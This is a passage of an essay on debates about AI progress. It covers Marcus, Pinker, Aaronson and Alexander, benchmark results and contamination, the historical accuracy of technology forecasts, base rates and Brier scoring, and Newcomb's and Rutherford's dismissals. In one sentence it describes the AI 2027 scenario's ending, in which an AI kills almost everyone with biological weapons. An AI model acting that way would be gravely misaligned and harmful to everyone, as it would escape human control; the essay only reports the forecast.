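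The two men therefore agreed that GPT-4 would fail at something, but disagreed about what a new failure would show. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus described the charge against people like him, which is that they say a task needs true intelligence and then, when a bigger pattern-matcher does it, find a harder one. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that Alexander had overstated his position by making him say that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. The difference matters because someone who says only that failures suggest a limit can gradually change their view as machines overcome them.

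The title of Marcus's essay was wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better than its predecessor on most tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 to December 2025 than before.

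Parts of the essay have held up better. LLMs still hallucinate, and training larger models on more text alone began to yield smaller improvements. In November 2024 the blog New Savanna reported that Marcus considered himself vindicated after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged a debate about scaling. Developers have since improved their models in other ways, such as giving them more time to reason, training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and letting them run programs. In 2025 Marcus argued that models using a code interpreter are the kind of hybrid he had recommended. He is partly right, because a code interpreter follows explicit rules. But neural networks write the code and control when it runs, so a defender of deep learning can claim the same success. The essay did not specify how much use of symbols would settle the dispute.

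### Pinker's doubts

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog in June 2022. Pinker separates the question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3 from the question of whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI. On the first, he defends Marcus and Davis against the charge of moving the goalposts. He argues that a scientist who suspects that two mechanisms differ has to keep devising more sensitive tests. He also points to other evidence of a difference, since GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words of training text, whereas children speak well after about three years.

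This is a good defence of the puzzles as psychology, but it does not settle the engineering question of whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the last. Pinker's answer to that was "Perhaps, though I doubt it," because he thought huge amounts of text could not make up for the lack of a model of the world. He also admitted that GPT-3 had already refuted his intuitions about what a large network could do.

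One of Pinker's supporting observations soon went out of date. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, because it was designed to extend text and not to express intentions. A year later an American judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The episode supports his worries about reliability, but it also shows that people were using the technology for real work.

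Pinker's deeper objection is to the idea of general intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. On this view, intelligence is not a single ability that a machine could keep increasing, so we should expect better gadgets but no superintelligence.

Aaronson replied with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times its normal speed. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. Most people would call such a machine superintelligent without having to define the word. If the brain is a kind of computer, the machine is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

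Pinker objected that Einstein was not exceptional on many subjects, including world government. He also argued that the number of possible theories is so vast that searching a thousand times faster would barely help, and that scientists would still have to wait for experiments. In the comments, Aaronson replied to the point about searching that the simulation is assumed to have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

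The point about experiments is stronger. Suppose a research project spends 60 per cent of its time on thinking and 40 per cent on waiting for laboratory results (the figures are invented). If the thinking became a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over 40 per cent as long as before, making it about two and a half times faster overall. This is a good reason to doubt that thinking a thousand times faster would produce a thousand times as many discoveries. But the need to wait for results does not show that there is anything AI cannot do, and making science two and a half times faster would still be a very large effect.

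In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (February 2023), Pinker described another failure. He had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that there was no information about noon. Pinker said the model did not grasp that people live for continuous stretches of time, because it had never come across a text that stated this explicitly. Current models answer the question easily.

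The exchange became a public quarrel in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that formal debates reward zingers and are a poor way to find the truth. He wrote warmly of Alexander and apologised for any offence, but stood by his view that most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

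Pinker's letter takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, IT之家's Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on the letter.

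In his reply, Alexander collects remarks Pinker made in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and concludes that Pinker seemed each time to think further improvement implausible. This is roughly fair to Pinker's doubt in 2022 that larger models would stop blundering. It is unfair to the 2023 interview, which Alexander quotes as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's sentence continues "but it will improve", and he predicted in the same interview that human feedback would make the blunders rarer. Pinker expected too little progress, as he now accepts, but he did not say that progress was over.

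Alexander also answers the claim that general intelligence is meaningless. The models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, although nobody trained them specifically for each. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He compares intelligence to size, since a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though people can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one.

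In 2022 Pinker had already compared such a factor in humans to horsepower, which is a real quantity but does not explain how a car moves. He is right, but horsepower still helps predict whether next year's car will be faster, and the single factor is similarly useful for forecasting, at least for tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Alexander expects later models to surpass people even at the things AI is now relatively bad at. He concedes that improvement will level off eventually, but says we have no compelling argument for placing that point just below human ability. We also have none for placing it far above human ability.

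Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered in November by citing a forecast of Alexander's that gave dates, and it is right to judge both men by what they put in writing. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. When they published it, Alexander and his co-authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, and 2027 was six weeks away when Pinker replied. Pinker adds that their median dates were somewhat later.

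Some people who were not critics of LLMs also forecast poorly. In a comment quoted in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson admits that he "utterly failed" to predict the success of deep learning. He had thought it stupid to suppose that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough, and had told people that it might take centuries to find out how to use the speed.

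### Tests built to be hard

A critic who says AI cannot do something can use a benchmark to make the claim precise. Researchers often build benchmarks from problems that the best current systems fail, so the critic can cite a low score instead of an anecdote. Three benchmarks of this kind have appeared since early 2025.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both, checked that people could solve them. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that might take a specialist weeks to solve.

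| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score | Change in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5 per cent, March 2025 | 84.6 per cent, February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | The later system used far more computing power per puzzle than the foundation's prize contest allows |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 per cent, March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7 per cent, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | None intended, but the same model scored 99.9 per cent with different supporting software |
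| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent, July 2025 | 97.6 per cent, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 50 problems at launch, 43 in the corrected set |

Each of these launch scores was badly out of date as evidence of what AI could not do after six to fourteen months. The revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the launch score for ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the later ones. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives the FrontierMath results and reports that Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems.

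Test conditions matter most for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test and manage its inputs and memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and higher with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The higher score is relevant to customers who will use those features, but only the lower one is a fair comparison with other models. The foundation does not claim that either score makes Astra an AGI.

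Results on ARC-AGI-2 also depend heavily on cost. The winners of its 2025 contest, working under a tight computing limit, scored about 24 per cent. A machine that can solve a puzzle only at great expense has the ability, but it may have little effect on the economy until the price falls.

These rises probably exaggerate how fast AI is improving in general. The designers chose problems because the systems of the day failed at them, so the scores had far more room to rise than to fall. Companies then worked to raise those scores. Someone who picked the tasks that AI does worst in an ordinary office, and kept them unpublished, would probably see slower progress.

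### Errors and leaks in the tests

High scores can also come from a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for programming, tests whether models can repair 500 real faults from open-source software, using automatic checks to judge each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had checks that rejected correct solutions.

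Memorising published repairs can raise a model's score above its actual skill, while faulty checks lower the score by rejecting correct but unexpected repairs. The faulty checks affected at least 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the set. A perfect programmer could therefore have scored as little as 84 per cent, and a model that scored much higher might have memorised the expected answers. We can't subtract one error from the other, because nobody knows how many points models gained from memorisation.

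*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) described a revision that also corrected errors in FrontierMath, affecting 42 per cent of problems across all tiers. OpenAI had paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, although Epoch withheld some. Both facts are reasons for caution about the exact scores. But errors in the answer key would mostly have lowered early scores, and the model to which Liam Price gave an Erdős problem could hardly have memorised the answer, since no solution was known.

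Pinker's question about Mabel has leaked in the same way. Since the interview appeared in 2023, the question and the correct answer have been on the internet for any model to read, so a right answer to the original wording now proves very little. A tester should change the name and the hours, or ask instead whether a shop that was bankrupt on Monday and Friday must have been bankrupt on Wednesday. (It need not have been, because a business can recover, which is why the question is a better test than another one about death.)

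### When a new threshold is fair

Chess shows that people can have a good reason to revise their idea of what matters. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Its win showed that a machine could excel at chess without general intelligence, so both enthusiasts and critics of AI had reason to stop treating chess as a sign of it.

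We can distinguish this kind of learning from evasion by asking whether the person stated the threshold before the result, and whether the new threshold follows from the reason they gave for the old one. Suppose a critic said in 1990 that chess matters because only a flexible mind could play it well. After Deep Blue, the critic could fairly ask for a machine that masters many unfamiliar games, because the original claim was about flexibility. Asking instead for a machine that enjoys winning would be evasion, because the original claim had nothing to do with enjoyment.

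Pinker's explanation of the Mabel failure passes the second part of this test. If the model failed because no text had spelled out the answer, models should also fail on other problems whose answers no text contains, such as how to play a newly invented game well. Models now do well on some of these problems, which counts against his explanation as well as his example. Higdon's argument that AGI is doubtful because nobody can define intelligence fails the first part, because it doesn't describe any result that would count.

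Marcus deserves credit for stating a threshold early. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks: following the plot of a film, doing the same for a novel, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept. The list is good because it names several different abilities in advance, so if a machine did well on the proofs but failed at cooking, Marcus could not then claim that cooking had been his only concern.

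Stating a threshold doesn't prevent arguments over whether a machine has reached it. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander recalled predicting that a few months of research would fix the mistakes image generators made with complicated scenes. A reader called Vitor thought the mistakes reflected a deeper problem, and they bet on five test pictures, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, with a deadline in June 2025. Within three months Alexander announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures were not good enough. A later model drew the scenes properly shortly before the deadline, so he was right that the mistakes would be fixed but far too optimistic about how soon.

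## The argument that such claims have always been wrong

People who doubt that AI will change much can point out that its enthusiasts have been wrong before. They reason that most past claims of a great upheaval failed and that the latest claim about AI resembles them, so it will probably fail too. This is an ordinary induction of the kind we rely on every day. It doesn't require any theory of what machines can do, only an accurate record of past claims and a good reason to group the new one with them.

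### Promises that failed before 2000

The history of AI supplies some of the best evidence for the argument. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four forecasts for the next ten years, including Simon's forecast about chess. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem, computers to write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". The theorem took about as long as the chess title. In 1996, almost thirty years after the deadline, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

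Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) argues that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism wrong. It also suggests that a field's experts may be too excited by its advances to see the difficulties.

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote this from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960. The prediction was wrong whichever date is used, though Muehlhauser found it less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, because employers would give machines the work where they had the greatest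 advantage over people.

Some forecasters pushed their dates back as the deadlines approached. I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back sixteen years and expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Governments lost patience with slow progress and cut funding. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in "immediate prospect". The United States then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

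Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. Many of the companies that sold them closed, and Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, ended without producing the promised intelligent computers. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned at a panel discussion in 1984 that inflated expectations could end in disaster, which he and his colleagues called an "AI winter".

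These failures were real, but popular accounts exaggerate how confident the field was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Nothing has yet refuted the last group's forecast, which meant some time after 2022. Muehlhauser also concludes that promoters of expert systems mostly promised useful specialised programs. The collapse of expert systems is therefore better evidence about AI as a business than about how soon a machine will match people.

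Hubert Dreyfus impressed Muehlhauser most. Dreyfus's 1965 paper appeared when few forecasts had come due, so he could hardly have argued from a record of failure. Muehlhauser judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits he read it knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. Because Dreyfus gave reasons, we can tell that his criticism stops applying when researchers change their methods, whereas we can't identify such a limit when a doubter says only that AI has always disappointed.

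### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than anecdotes. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle when a forecaster gave a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be wrong whatever happens.

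Predictions of human-level AI also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The distance is suspiciously convenient for forecasters, because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before the date arrives. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. However, Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

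Their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) concluded in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had probably misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Good and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else.

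The people closest to the problem were therefore the most optimistic. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon. The sample is too small to settle this, and it is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

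If forecasters in every decade say AI is twenty years away, their forecasts contain little information about when it will arrive. That is a reason to give them little weight, but not evidence for the opposite forecast. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much greater uncertainty about any date, which should make us take both earlier and later dates more seriously. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that when forecasts differ by a century, many must be wrong, but the whole set may still be informative.

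### Forecasts about other technologies

The argument is often about technology in general, and researchers have checked several large sets of old forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight panellists to grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

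Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that each innovation had a 90 per cent chance, their Brier score is the average of 0.01 for each of the 45 successes and 0.81 for each of the 55 failures, which is 0.45. Someone who gave every item a probability of zero would also have scored 0.45, because 0 and 90 per cent are equally far from the actual success rate of 45 per cent. Answering 50 per cent throughout would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower Brier scores mean smaller errors.

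Muehlhauser warns that no poll from 1967 shows which forecasts seemed obvious at the time, and that many of the forecasts were vague. Kahn and Wiener may also have meant something weaker by their 90 to 95 per cent, though Muehlhauser thinks they did not. An outside panel is still a better judge than the forecaster. The futurist behind Andy Hinesight reports accuracy of about 67 per cent for himself and his colleagues, and says that Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent.

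Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than about half were. He explains that in 1967 forecasters could already see computers and communication equipment becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, and could work out what people would do with them. Simon and Newell also made forecasts about computers in that period, but did badly. A likely reason is that their forecasts depended on new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs hard work and money, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new idea, which they usually can't.

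*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on the accuracy of 300 forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the researchers could not explain this from their data.

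Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found the same in 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects including population and energy. This counts against the belief that forecasters always predict events too early. But the comparison leaves out predictions that never came true, because nobody can measure a forecast's timing error until the event happens. The forecasts Mullins studied also came from sober documents, such as United Nations reports, whose writers seldom predicted revolutionary change.

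Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Forecasters were worst at predicting the effects of new technology, which is a reason for caution about any claim about how AI will affect society, including the claim that it will have no effect.

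The premise that most claims fail is therefore roughly correct, but successes were not rare in these studies. Many of the forecasts were about particular inventions, so claims of general upheaval have probably done worse.

### A rule that is almost always right

The argument looks strongest when failures outnumber successes by hundreds to one. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people in such cases who rely on a simple rule, or heuristic, instead of a full examination. In one example, a guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. It has always been the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. In another example, a futurist dismisses every announcement, and his rock reads "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING".

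The first harm is that a person who follows the rule can't detect the exception, and detecting exceptions is what we pay experts to do. The second harm is false confidence, which Alexander illustrates with an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes advisers who are confident and right, so after 500 years only followers of the rock remain. The chance of 500 quiet years in a row is about 61 per cent, so their perfect record is not much evidence of skill.

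To see the size of the second harm, suppose that an honest adviser would raise the alarm before 80 per cent of eruptions and in 10 per cent of quiet years. Her reassurance is 4.5 times as likely in a quiet year as before an eruption (0.9 divided by 0.2). If three such advisers work independently and all reassure the queen, the chance of an eruption falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 91,000. But three followers of the rock would reassure the queen whether or not an eruption was coming, so the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. If she mistakes them for honest advisers, she will think an eruption about ninety times less likely than it is.

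When ten commentators dismiss a claim about AI, their agreement is strong evidence against it if each has examined the claim separately, but if all ten are repeating that such claims always fail, we learn nothing beyond the base rate we already knew.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, thinks Alexander overrates the rock. Alexander supposes that his futurist would have the best Brier score of all. Mowshowitz replies that the futurist would lose if anybody kept score, because some strange things do happen and a forecaster who gave them almost no chance takes a large penalty. He also doubts that a rule for dismissing odd ideas could be right 99.9 per cent of the time, unless the ideas are physically impossible. For treatments proposed during the Covid pandemic, he isn't sure it would manage even 90 per cent.

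Mowshowitz blames the incentives more than the experts. The queen got reassurance because she rewarded it, and he suggests that she reward justified warnings and become suspicious if many years pass without one. He also thinks the false consensus is partly the listener's fault. A listener who knows the rule can guess that the experts know it too, so their agreement with it should hardly change the listener's mind. When the rule is right only 90 per cent of the time, Mowshowitz would give the experts' agreement more weight, because they can at least confirm that the case is typical.

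Mowshowitz thinks the best forecaster should keep the rock on their desk as a reminder not to get overexcited. This is good advice, and it fits Alexander's argument better than Mowshowitz suggests, since both want people to start from the base rate. They differ mainly over how often experts stop there and who is to blame when they do.

### The price of missing the exception

An invented example shows how much a forecaster can gain by studying claims rather than relying only on the rule. Out of 1,000 claims of upheaval, 10 are true. Preparing for a claim costs 1 unit of money and prevents all the harm, while being unprepared for a true claim causes a loss of 100 units. One person dismisses every claim, and another believes them all. A third person studies the claims and gives 30 of them a probability of 30 per cent each; 9 of those are true. She gives the other 970 a probability of 0.1 per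 cent each, and one of those is true.

| Policy | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give every claim 0 and never prepare | 0.0100 | 1,000 |
| Give every claim 1 and always prepare | 0.9900 | 1,000 |
| Give 30 claims 0.3 and prepare for those | 0.0073 | 130 |

The person who dismisses everything makes 10 errors of size 1, for a score of 10/1,000. The forecaster's squared errors add up to 9 × 0.49 for the true claims she picked out and 21 × 0.09 for the false ones. The true claim she missed adds almost 1 and the other 969 claims add almost nothing, so her total is about 7.3 and her score is about 7.3/1,000. She pays 30 to prepare for the 30 claims she picked out and 100 for the one she missed.

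The forecaster never thinks that any claim is more likely than not. If she had to answer yes or no, she would say no a thousand times and be right 99 per cent of the time, like the rock. Counting right and wrong answers therefore measures none of her skill. The Brier score measures some of it, but it weights every event equally, and her forecasts are valuable mostly because being unprepared would do so much harm.

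She would still do better than the others if only 3 of her 30 claims were true. Her total would be 730, with 30 for preparation and 700 for the seven true claims she missed, compared with 1,000 for the others. If she picked the 30 at random, she would catch 0.3 true claims on average, and her average total would be 1,000, the same as theirs.

Whether to act on a warning also depends on the cost of preparing. If preparing cost 5 units instead of 1, a warning with a 2 per cent chance of being right would not be worth acting on, but the forecaster's 30 claims, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, still would be. Mowshowitz defends a weatherman in Alexander's essay who never predicts a hurricane, because cancelling voyages is expensive and his rivals' warnings may be right only 2 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz says the calculation is very different for a danger that could kill everyone,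 such as an unsafe artificial general intelligence. In the comments, a former lifeguard estimated that someone was drowning in about one of every 100,000 checks of the pool, so a lifeguard who was right 99.9 per cent of the time would have had a terrible record.

### Choosing the reference class

In the example, we knew that 10 claims in 1,000 were true. For AI, we have to choose a reference class first, and that choice can decide the answer. Mowshowitz makes this point about sceptics, whose success rate depends on which ideas they count as sounding ridiculous.

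Suppose someone claims that within ten years AI will do most of the work that people now do at a computer. We might compare this with the dated predictions of human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, where all 15 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong. With a base rate of zero, no evidence could ever change our minds, so statisticians often use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a rate of 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. We might instead compare the claim with the two earlier AI booms, which both ended in disappointment. The same rule then gives 1 in 4, because two failures are much weaker evidence than fifteen.

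An enthusiast would rather compare AI with general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread through most of the economy. All of these changed the world, but technologies that didn't are left off the list. A fair comparison would include every technology that serious people once expected to become general-purpose. Nobody has a complete count of those, so the table uses an assumed success rate of one in five.

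The last column shows the probability after one new piece of evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The independent evaluator in the earlier example about hype provided evidence that strong.

| Reference class | Base rate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of upheaval in the invented example | 1% | 7% |
| Dated predictions of human-level AI | 6% | 33% |
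| Candidates for general-purpose technology (assumed) | 20% | 67% |
| Earlier AI booms | 25% | 73% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, all fields | 45% | 87% |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, computers and communication | 80% | 97% |

Two people can reach 7 per cent and 97 per cent from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake, so they should argue about which past cases resemble the claim. Kahn and Wiener's successful predictions included many applications of technology that already worked and was getting cheaper. They are a good comparison for a claim that firms will use today's AI more widely, but a poor one for a claim that depends on an invention nobody has made. Few of the failed predictions of human-level AI came from people who had a working general-purpose system, so comparing claims about what LLMs will do next with those failures may be too pessimistic.

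Every prediction that sets too early a date for human-level AI will fail, even if such AI is eventually built. People predicted powered flight for centuries before 1903 and were wrong each time. A long run of failed predictions is some evidence that the task is difficult, but we would see such a run whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or never.

Sometimes the choice of class does not affect what we should do. At the costs in the invented example, preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 per cent, and every figure in the last column is well above that. A firm that must bet its whole budget on the claim needs much better odds, so the difference between 33 and 87 per cent could decide whether it goes ahead.

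## Earlier technologies that experts dismissed

People who expect a great deal from AI respond to its long record of failed promises by arguing that experts once dismissed aeroplanes, atomic energy and the internet, so we should take little notice when experts doubt AI. Like the argument from failed promises, this one relies on past cases. Its strength depends on what the doubters said, why they said it, and how many other doubters were right.

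The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes of this kind into failures of nerve and failures of imagination in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. A failure of nerve happens when someone has all the facts needed to see that something is possible but won't draw that conclusion. A failure of imagination happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for important facts that are still undiscovered.

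### Simon Newcomb and the flying machine

In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, argued in the magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* that larger flying machines would be harder to get off the ground. If one machine is twice as long, wide and high as another of the same shape, it has eight times the weight (2³) but only four times the wing area (2²), so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that inventors would need a new metal or a new force to lift a man.

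The geometry is correct, but Newcomb did not calculate the effect of speed. The lift on a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed, so the larger machine can carry its load by flying about 41 per cent faster (√2 times the speed). It then needs about 41 per cent more engine power per kilogram, which is a handicap but does not set a maximum size.

Newcomb could have started from a machine that already flew. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model weighing roughly 10 kilograms for about a kilometre over the Potomac River, not far from Newcomb's home in Washington. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. By the same rule, a copy of Langley's model enlarged to that weight would have to fly about 1.8 times as fast and would need about 1.8 times as much power per kilogram. That would be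 difficult to engineer, but it does not require a new force. The Wrights did not need a new metal either, because they stretched cotton over a braced wooden frame.

In an October 1903 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), Newcomb raised another objection. He argued that speed alone holds the machine up, and asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" Glider pilots had already shown that they could land. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute describes trials of full-sized gliders carrying a rider, who balanced with small movements of his feet and needed larger ones only to land. The latest news supported Newcomb's view, however, since Langley's full-sized machine had fallen into the Potomac two weeks before the article appeared. The Wrights flew on 17 December, eight weeks after the article.

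In the same article, quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry us between continents faster than a bird. But he was slow to change his mind about flight with existing materials. *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906) reprinted his case against the flying machine after the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, though they had shown their machine to few people and many newspapers did not believe them. *The Limits of Flight* (The Dominion, October 1908) reported that he still did not share the public's impression of great progress, but he had probably written the article it discussed before Wilbur Wright's first public flights in France that August.

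Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later contrasted a pilot's journey across half of America with Newcomb's claim that "no possible combination of known substances" would make long flights practicable. Clarke rightly classed Newcomb's mistake as a failure of nerve. The facts about lift, gliders and Langley's model were available, but Newcomb inferred a firm limit from a rule that implies only that larger machines are harder to build.

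### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that people who expected to get power from splitting atoms were talking "moonshine". Reports differ on whether he qualified this claim. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that applies only to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The version from *The Times* of London, given by Today in Science History, has no such limit, and neither does *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times article *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran the news under the words "A theory exploded" and reported that experiments had disproved the hope. According to a 1939 biography, Rutherford added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial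 use.

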